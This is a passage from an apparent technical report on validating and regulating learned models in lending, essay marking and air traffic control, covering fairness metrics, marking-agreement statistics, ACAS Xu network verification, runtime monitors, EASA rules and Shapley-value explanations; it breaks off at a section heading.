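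The complaint about reasons is partly overstated. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in choosing a tier is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as adverse action notices, which tell US applicants why a lender refused them. But this factor only affects how closely an examiner might look, and gives applicants nothing new. Most credit models are not generative, so they fall under the April guidance, which has no section on fair lending.

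Better Markets has a stronger case on inconsistency. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an instruction that banks should not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, along with a suggestion that the board and senior management may set one. The same passage gives boards a role in governing AI, but only describes what they "may" do.

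Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks for more in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The statement's five principles include independent validation, and the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The statement does not exclude generative AI, and the PRA asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that fall outside its definition of a model. The statement sets expectations rather than detailed rules, but supervisors expect banks to assess themselves against it and correct shortcomings.

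### Why fairness tests conflict

A model can pass the usual validation tests and still treat groups of applicants very differently. Fairness testers check for this by comparing approval rates, errors and calibration between groups. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are wrong for many individuals, so the group comparisons are less certain than they look.

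Testers also have to choose a measure of fairness, and the obvious ones can conflict. For a lender that refuses everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter, four quantities matter:

- b, the base rate: the share of the group that would default
- PPV, the precision: the share of flagged people who would default
- FNR, the miss rate: the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags

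The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017, in work on predicting reoffending, that these quantities constrain each other:

FPR = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The model correctly flags a share b × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as defaulters. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − b, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate.

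Suppose the precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.3 in both groups, but 10% of one group would default and 20% of the other. With 3,000 applicants in each:

| | Group with 10% defaults | Group with 20% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged and would default | 210 | 420 |
| Flagged but would repay | 140 | 280 |
| Would repay | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 11.7% |

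In both groups, 60% of the people the lender refuses would have defaulted, so it can truthfully say that a refusal means the same in each. But a reliable borrower in the group with more defaults can correctly object that she was more than twice as likely to be refused as a reliable borrower in the other group. The arguments over Wisconsin's dropout warnings had the same structure.

More careful programming can't remove the conflict, because when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, at least one of the three measures must differ between groups. A lender could equalise the false positive rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but then precision or miss rates would differ, and US law generally forbids lenders from applying different credit standards by race. The base rates may also reflect past discrimination, which can leave people poorer and so more likely to default.

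### Mortgages and noisy credit files

A model can produce unequal results across racial groups even when race is not one of its inputs. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked US mortgage application records, which include race, to later repayments on loans made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with a logistic model and with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to get a lower risk estimate from it than from the logistic model.

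The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates from these predictions. With the random forest, slightly more people got a loan, and the gap in approvals between racial groups narrowed slightly. The gap in interest rates widened, and rates also varied more within each group, particularly among Black and Hispanic borrowers. Anyone who tested only approval rates would have concluded that the random forest was slightly fairer.

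Fuster and colleagues found that most of this change came from the random forest's ability to fit more complicated relationships between ordinary features and default. Little of it came from the model working out borrowers' race from their other features, so removing features that reveal race would not have helped much. However, they simulated the market, and their data cover only people who had received a mortgage in the years of cautious lending after the financial crisis.

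In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson studied the data behind credit scores instead of the scoring model. They found that the scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mostly because these borrowers' credit files contain less useful information.

A noisy file hurts reliable applicants because a sensible lender trusts it less and falls back on the average:

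estimated risk = average risk + reliability × (risk suggested by the file − average risk)

Suppose the average risk is 10%, an applicant's file suggests 5%, and the lender refuses anyone above 7%. If the file's reliability is 0.8, the estimate is 6% and she gets the loan. If its reliability is 0.5, the estimate is 7.5% and the lender refuses her. The same formula makes a risky applicant with a noisy file look safer than she is, so the lender also grants more bad loans.

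Blattner and Nelson used a structural model of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approvals. This change is hypothetical, since millions of people cannot suddenly acquire longer credit histories. If they are right that the data cause most of the problem, adding records such as rent payments will reduce the disparity more than searching for a fairer algorithm.

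### The search for a less discriminatory model

A better algorithm can still help where the data allow it. Developers who train many models on the same loans often find that several are almost equally accurate but reject different applicants. A lender can therefore look for a model with smaller disparities. It might drop or transform features, change the training settings, or add a penalty for unequal results, and then compare the accuracy and disparities of all the versions.

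Suppose a lender's current model has an AUC of 0.800 and approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. One of 200 variants has an AUC of 0.797 and approves 58% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. On a test sample of a few thousand loans, the difference in AUC could easily be chance, so the lender has little reason to prefer its current model. But the smaller disparity could also be partly luck, since the lender picked the best of 200 results. The lender should check the chosen model on loans not used in the search.

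The choice is harder when accuracy clearly falls. The law firm Relman Colfax spent several years examining the online lender Upstart's model under an agreement with civil rights groups. When the review ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether an alternative with smaller disparities was accurate enough to adopt.

The legal reason for such searches is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if another practice would meet that need with less discriminatory effect.

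Federal agencies have been retreating from the disparate-impact doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 made enforcing it a low priority, and in July the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against credit discrimination. Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks* reports that, from January 2026, OCC examiners also no longer had to carry out regular fair-lending risk assessments at community banks.

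Searching for alternatives is still useful to lenders despite the retreat by federal regulators. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them. States can also apply their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it accused of using an underwriting model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. A lender with customers in many states therefore has a reason to keep records of the alternatives it tested.

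### How closely a program agrees with human markers

Exam boards usually test a marking program against people who have marked the same essays, since no later event reveals the right mark. The simplest measure is the percentage of essays to which the program and a person give the same mark, but this treats a difference of one mark like a difference of three. The percentage can also be high by chance if most essays share one mark.

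Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. It squares the difference between the two marks on each essay, adds up the squares, and compares the total with the total expected if the program gave out the same marks at random:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared differences ÷ squared differences expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a program mark 100 essays from 1 to 3:

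| | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Person gives 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Person gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 60 essays and differ by one mark on 40, so the observed total is 40 × 1 = 40. To find the chance total, multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 100. This gives 48 essays that differ by one mark and 18 that differ by two, for a total of 48 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 120:

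QWK = 1 − 40 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.67

Suppose another program gives out the same number of 1s, 2s and 3s. It agrees with the person on 70 essays, differs by one mark on 20 and by two on 10. It has more exact matches, but the ten two-mark errors bring its observed total to 20 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 60, so its QWK is only 0.50.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer, researchers at the US testing organisation ETS, proposed thresholds in 2012 that many testing programmes still use:

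| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| QWK between program and person | At least 0.70 |
| Correlation between their marks | At least 0.70 |
| Fall in agreement compared with two people | No more than 0.10 |
| Difference in average marks, all students | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
| Difference in average marks, any group of students | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

At a correlation of 0.70, one set of marks accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49). The comparison with the agreement between two people keeps a program from passing too easily when an essay question is simple to mark. If two people reach a QWK of 0.85 and the program reaches 0.72 with a person, the program passes the 0.70 threshold but fails this comparison because its agreement is 0.13 lower. The stricter limit for groups is meant to catch problems such as a program systematically undermarking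 students who write in a second language.

### Language models as markers

A 2026 study of undergraduate essays found that ChatGPT could not reliably reproduce human marks. Times Higher Education reports that the researchers gave 50 bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT, with seven marking criteria and four kinds of prompt. The models usually gave higher average marks than people did, and in one case the marks differed by 40 points out of 100. The models tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

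The models were fairly consistent when they marked the same essay again with the same prompt, and their overall marks were close to the human average. Neither finding is strong evidence of good marking. A program that gave every essay 60 would be perfectly consistent and might match the average exactly, but its QWK would be 0. There were also considerable differences on individual criteria, which partly cancelled out in the overall marks. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether students could use ChatGPT to judge their own drafts, and a student who gets wrong marks on individual criteria will work on the wrong things.

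The comparison used only fifty essays, and Times Higher Education reports considerable disagreement among human markers, so model error may not explain all of the mismatch. The researchers suggest that clearer criteria might help, because a model may not reliably distinguish "excellent" from "outstanding". Times Higher Education doesn't name the two versions of ChatGPT, and academic studies often appear a year or more after the experiments, so the results may not apply to the models available in late 2026.

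An earlier study with a named model found the opposite bias. In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by US school students on a scale from 1 to 6. Its marks averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human markers. That gap of 0.9 points is at least 0.36 standard deviations, because marks between 1 and 6 can't have a standard deviation above 2.5. This is more than twice the limit Williamson and colleagues set. For Asian American students, the gap was 1.1 points.

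GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so this isn't evidence about current models either. The two studies also used different essays, instructions and scales, any of which could explain why one found generous marking and the other severe marking. A school would have to test its exact model version, prompt and marking scheme on its own students' essays, and repeat the test after each change. Subtracting a few marks to correct for "AI generosity" wouldn't be enough.

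### Why agreement does not prove validity

A program may pass every agreement test without measuring writing quality. If essay length correlated at 0.70 with human marks, a program that only counted words would meet the correlation threshold, at least until students learned to pad their essays.

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several students built the BABEL generator to show this weakness. It produced grammatical nonsense full of long words, and commercial marking programs gave some of its essays high scores. Agreement tests hadn't revealed the weakness because ordinary students don't hand in such essays.

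Human marks can be biased too, and a program trained on them will reproduce the bias, much as a money-laundering model reproduces its analysts' habits. If markers give too much credit for fashionable vocabulary, a program that ignored the vocabulary and judged the argument would agree with them less. A high QWK therefore supports the claim that the program can imitate these markers on essays like these, which is a weaker claim than that its marks reflect writing ability.

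Exam boards can look for evidence of the stronger claim in three ways. They can check whether the program's marks predict the same students' results on other writing tasks as well as human marks do. They can have several experts mark a sample carefully, discuss their disagreements and settle on a mark, which is a better standard than one hurried marker's score. They can also alter essays by correcting the spelling, swapping the argument for one on a different topic, or repeating a paragraph, and see how the marks change. If repeating a paragraph raises the mark, the program has a fault, however closely its marks match human marks on ordinary essays.

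## Showing that a learned component is safe enough for air traffic

An air traffic service can tolerate very few errors in software that helps keep aircraft apart, and the most serious errors are too rare to count in tests. Aviation engineers therefore start from the harm a fault could do and work back to the evidence they need. An exam board, by contrast, can test a marking program on thousands of essays and accept that it gets some wrong.

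### From hazard to target

Engineers begin by listing hazards, such as "the software fails to show a conflict between two aircraft". They judge how bad the outcome could be, and the severity determines how often they will tolerate it. For large aircraft the usual scale is:

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
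| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, discomfort or slight injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The same logic applies to air traffic services on the ground, which have their own targets. In 2001, for example, EUROCONTROL set a limit under which air traffic management in Europe could directly contribute to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours.

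The next step is to divide the target among the components. Suppose a learned tool warns planning controllers of conflicts, and the service tolerates one collision in 10 billion operating hours because of conflicts the tool misses. A missed conflict ends in a collision only if the controller overlooks it too, the ground conflict alert fails to prevent it, and so does TCAS, the collision avoidance system on the aircraft. If each of these safeguards fails one time in ten:

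tolerable rate for the tool = 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one dangerous miss in ten million hours. The multiplication works only if each 0.1 is the chance that a safeguard fails when the ones before it have already failed. A controller who has come to rely on the tool might overlook half of the conflicts it misses, which would lower the tolerable rate to 2 × 10⁻⁸. In discussing medical imaging, where a doctor remains responsible for acting on a model's advice, the National Academies committee says that safety-critical engineering generally expects a system to comply without human intervention.

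Engineers can measure how often a hardware part wears out, but they have no agreed way to calculate how often a design error, present in software from the first day, will cause a failure. Aviation standards therefore require more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would have more severe effects. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A, the strictest, where independent staff must also check more of the work. Ground software has a parallel standard with its own levels.

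### Why the usual software checks fail

In conventional development, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a few lines of code can satisfy each of them. For example, "Sound the alarm if two aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart within two minutes" becomes a calculation, a comparison and a signal. Testers write tests for every requirement and trace every line of code back to a requirement, treating any code they can't trace as suspect. At the stricter levels, they also check whether their tests ran every line and every branch.

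A trained network can pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. The code is a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, so a single test may run every line. The behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, describes this as the gap in current certification, because a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, whereas people design ordinary software for other people to audit.

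The requirements are also incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) goes further and calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems. That claim is a little too strong for simple applications. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that fitted learned components into conventional processes up to level C, including a component that recognises runway signs.

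### How far testing can go

If nobody can trace the design, the obvious alternative is to run the tool for a long time and count its failures. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a failure rate below one in ten million hours, testers need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the tool would take about 3,400 years, and 100 copies would take 34. If a single failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. A target of one failure in 100,000 hours needs only 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in about four months, so this kind of testing is practical for less critical functions.

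The hours also have to be representative. If 90% of the 30 million hours were quiet nights with no potential conflicts, only 3 million would test whether the tool detects them. If engineers retrain the model, they have to start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply. Analysts also have to work out afterwards which conflicts the tool should have shown, because its failures may not be visible in the radar record. If the tool misses a conflict but the controller sees it and turns one aircraft early, the record shows two aircraft passing safely.

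### What simulation and backups can add

Simulators can supply the hours quickly. A thousand copies running at 100 times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in 12.5 days. The result describes the simulated traffic, however, and real traffic includes situations that nobody programmed. If such situations arise u times an hour and the tool fails in a share f of them, then roughly:

upper bound on the real rate = 3 ÷ n + u × f

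Suppose a situation missing from the simulator occurs once in 100,000 hours, and the tool fails in a tenth of such cases. This adds 10⁻⁶ failures per hour to the failure rate, which is ten times the whole target. Running the simulation for longer would not reveal these failures.

Simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulator is trustworthy. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) presents an assurance case for a digital twin of UK en route airspace, the kind of simulator on which Project Bluebird trains its agents. For the twin's learned parts, its developers borrowed objectives from EASA's guidance. They call the case a work in progress and do not yet aim to meet certification requirements.

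An independent backup reduces the evidence needed far more. If the learned tool fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, testers can support the tool's rate with 30,000 hours without a failure, and the backup's with 3,000 cases in which it had to act and did.

This arithmetic depends on the two failing independently. If 1% of the tool's failures come from a faulty radar feed that also makes the backup fail, those failures alone occur at 10⁻⁶ an hour, again ten times the target. Separate development teams don't guarantee independence. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more shared failures than chance would produce. Two networks trained on the same traffic records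 are likely to share even more failures. The safety argument is stronger if the backup uses geometry or fixed rules and has its own source of data.

### ACAS X and the network that replaced a table

A few small networks can be formally verified, which means mathematicians can prove how the network behaves for every input in a range rather than only test it. The best-studied example is ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

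The designers of ACAS X described an encounter between two aircraft as a set of states, each combining distance, direction, speeds and so on. They gave a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert, then used dynamic programming to find the best advice. The computation starts at the last moment of the encounter and works backwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

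Here s is the present state, a is a possible advisory, R is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number, and P is the probability of moving to state s′ a moment later. The last term is the value of the best advisory available there. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.05% with an order to climb, staying silent has a value of −50 and the order has a value of −15, so the system alerts. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the values are −5 and −11, so it stays silent.

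Repeating this for every state produces a lookup table for use in flight. Christensen and colleagues estimate the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, still exceeds 2 gigabytes after researchers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, too little to hold even the thinned table.

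Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the thinned table. Each has about 13,000 parameters, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), so all 45 need only a few megabytes. But the networks only approximate the table, and a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

### What Reluplex and later tools proved

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that searches for such wrong answers. It works on networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The user specifies a property, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program looks for any input that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs it covers.

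A tiny network shows how this works. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.2. Testing a hundred values of x would support this without proving it. The program instead assumes that y is above 1.2 and checks two cases. If x is at least 0.5, h₂ is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, h₁ is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the property is true.

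An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and each can double the number of cases to check, giving up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input under the ReLU function, repairs the mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into two cases only where necessary.

The researchers checked ten properties on the prototype ACAS Xu networks and proved most of them. Several checks on individual networks ran out of time. In others, the program found inputs that broke the property. Engineers can examine these faulty cases and retrain the network.

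Later tools are faster but less precise. ReluVal calculates a lower and upper bound on each unit's value and carries these bounds through the network. In the small example, simple bounds would put h₁ and h₂ each between 0 and 1, and so y between 0 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove the property. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 and repeating the calculation gives the right limit of 1. Other researchers checked whole encounters, following the aircraft's movement as it obeyed one advisory after another. According to Christensen and colleagues, a comparison of several methods for collision avoidance found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

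Christensen and colleagues used a different method, which they call a Safety Net. They compared a network with the table at every grid point and stored the entries the network got wrong. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state isn't listed. In their best designs for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries. The combined system matched the table at every grid point and was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice. The full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger, so an exhaustive comparison would be much harder. Aircraft also fly between grid points, where the match isn't guaranteed.

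### What such a proof leaves out

All these results concern the advice for a given input, and the input may be wrong. If a faulty sensor places another aircraft two miles to the left of its true position, the network can give the advice proved correct for that input and still steer its own aircraft towards the other one. Engineers can widen the range of inputs covered by the proof to allow for ordinary measurement errors, but this doesn't help if the sensor misses the other aircraft altogether, because the network then receives no data about it.

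The table can also be wrong. Its designers had to assume how quickly pilots respond, how other aircraft move, and how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided collision. If pilots respond more slowly than the designers assumed, a network that matches the table perfectly will reproduce the mistake. As defined earlier, checking that the network agrees with the table is verification. To validate the table, engineers need evidence from flight trials, recorded encounters and simulations, which has all the limits of testing. Proven properties leave a similar gap, because they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down.

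ACAS X is also unusually well suited to proof, because the table gives the right answer for every case. No such table exists for future arrival times or for what controllers will say. For a speech recogniser, engineers could at best prove something narrower, such as that a little background noise never changes a recognised height.

### Monitors that hand over to a simpler system

Engineers who can't prove that a learned component is correct can still limit the damage its errors cause. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks the component during operation. For the conflict tool, the monitor might check that the radar data is fresh and that the traffic resembles the conditions in which engineers tested the tool. It might also compare the tool's output with a straight-line projection of each flight. If a check fails, the monitor replaces the learned prediction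 on the controller's display with the straight-line projection.

The safety argument then rests mainly on the monitor and the simpler system, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way. They have to show that the monitor catches enough of the dangerous errors and that the simpler system is safe to use alone. They also have to show that the switch happens early enough, because a warning that the last five minutes of predictions were wrong may come too late.

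A sensitive monitor also switches when nothing is wrong. Christensen and colleagues say that TCAS often raises false alerts, which is one reason for replacing it. If engineers used the TCAS rules to check ACAS X and gave those rules priority in every disagreement, pilots would get the old false alerts back. A better monitor overrides ACAS X only when its advice is clearly dangerous, but it misses more of the subtle errors.

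### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, known as NPA 2025-07. Four levels of AI come from the agency's earlier roadmap:

| Level | Relation between software and person | Possible use in air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old traffic records |
| 1 | Assists a person | Predicting conflicts or landing times |
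| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Giving routine instructions while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Running a sector alone |

EASA's levels indicate how much authority the software has. SMART would be at Level 1 because people approve its recommendations, although EASA's rules do not bind the FAA. EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). The safety effect of a failure is a separate criterion, so a Level 1 tool can still need strong evidence.

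Developers would have to define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the component is meant to work. For an arrival-time predictor, these might include aircraft types, runway layouts and wind speeds. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the data for training, validation and testing must represent these conditions, and that developers must keep the data sets independent and record where the data came from. EASA would not let a safety-related system keep learning in service. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

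Showing that the data has no gaps is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes an approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check each one. Three variables cut into ten intervals each produce 1,000 boxes, but ten variables produce 10 billion, so records of ten million flights would leave at least 99.9% of them empty. Many of those boxes describe impossible combinations, but somebody has to decide which ones. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive the domain of one network from assumptions about the whole system.

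EASA replaces code tracing with learning assurance, which is evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model meet their requirements. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. EASA uses a W because developers verify the model twice, first after training and again after installing it on the real hardware. They also have to estimate how well the model will perform on new data and show that it is stable across the domain, including at the edges.

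The human factors requirements cover training, alerts and ways to override the software. EASA accepts that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough alone. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. According to Halldale, the association believes that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. This conflicts with Level 2, which allows automatic decisions under supervision. The objection to black boxes is too broad if it rules out every model that people can't interpret. Nobody can interpret the 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network, yet researchers have proved more about it than testers could establish about many ordinary programs. The association's objection is stronger against large models that lack comparable evidence.

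The proposal is also how the EU AI Act reaches aviation. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that aviation rules take account of these requirements. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, controller licences and ground equipment.

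### Unfinished standards

None of this was binding by autumn 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation, including air traffic services. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) listed it as expected in 2026, but EASA had not yet released it in September.

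EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper, the technical guidance behind the rules, on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on Level 3 AI, symbolic AI, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. An agent that learned to control traffic in a simulator would need guidance of this kind.

The detailed industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing it together since 2019, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The target publication date has moved from the end of 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026, the date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page in late October. Regulators are likely to accept the standard as a way to comply with EASA's rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile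 Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It also goes no higher than level C for aircraft and the corresponding levels for ground systems. On the aircraft scale, a component that must fail less than once in ten million hours belongs at level B, so developers could not use the standard for it. The same limit would probably exclude collision avoidance, where researchers have the strongest proofs. The committee chose this limit as a precaution against new and poorly understood risks, and left reinforcement learning to a later issue.

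The US FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It separates learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which changes in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan and contains no pass-or-fail test for developers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

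### Building the safety case with AMLAS

Developers who can't wait for these standards can use AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It guides them through a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, each with a template for the argument and a list of the evidence to collect. For the conflict tool, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the developers must show |
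|---|---|
| Scope | The tool's task, its setting, and the safety requirement it inherits: one dangerous miss in ten million hours |
| Safety requirements | What this means for the model, such as how early it must show each conflict and in which weather |
| Data | The examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | The choice of model and training method was sound |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use |
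| Deployment | It still does so in the real system, with real radar and a monitor |

The stages of AMLAS connect the training data to the hazard, so a reviewer can ask why a set of examples is good enough for that danger. But AMLAS takes the safety requirement from the hazard analysis of the whole system. If engineers overestimated the other safeguards in that analysis, the tool can pass every later stage and still be too dangerous. The method also gives no new way to show a rate of one in ten million hours, so that claim would still need a backup or a proof.

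Writing a safety case can also encourage people to look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such failures with Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers record and answer "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the conflict tool, one defeater would be that controllers have stopped looking for conflicts the tool does not show. The service could test this in a simulator by hiding some conflicts from the tool's display and counting how many the controllers find.

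## Giving reasons for a decision

Tests and safety cases can justify trusting a system overall, but they don't tell a woman whose loan application failed why the lender turned her down. What makes an explanation good depends on what the person asking wants to do with it:

| Who asks | Purpose | What the explanation needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's validator | To find faults in the model | How the model responds to many kinds of case, in technical detail |
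| An affected person who disputes the decision | To correct or contest it | The data about her that counted, and the factors behind the result |
| An affected person who wants a different result next time | To learn what to change | A change she can actually make that would alter the decision |

Suppose a lender's software has counted a transfer between an applicant's own accounts as a missed payment. If the refusal letter mentions a missed payment, she can dispute it. A letter that only advised her to pay her bills on time would be useless, because she already does. The validator needs to know how many other files contain the same mistake, which an explanation of one case can't show.

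### Shapley values

A lender with a logistic scorecard can read each feature's effect from its weight. With boosted trees, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the prediction among the features. A popular rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share a group's gains among its members.

Suppose a model uses only income and debts, and predicts a 14% risk of default for one applicant:

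| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Income only | 8% |
| Debts only | 9% |
| Both | 14% |

Income raises the risk by 3 points if it comes first (from 5% to 8%) and by 5 points if it comes second (from 9% to 14%). The average, 4 points, is the Shapley value of income. Debts add 4 points if they come first and 6 if they come second, so their value is 5. The two values add up to the 9-point gap between 5% and 14%. The order matters because low income and high debts together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that extra risk equally between them.

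With n features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S stands for each group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

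The model can't run with an input missing, so the software typically replaces each unknown input with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. The 5% is therefore the average prediction for a comparison group, called the baseline, and every Shapley value compares the applicant with that group.

### Counterfactual explanations

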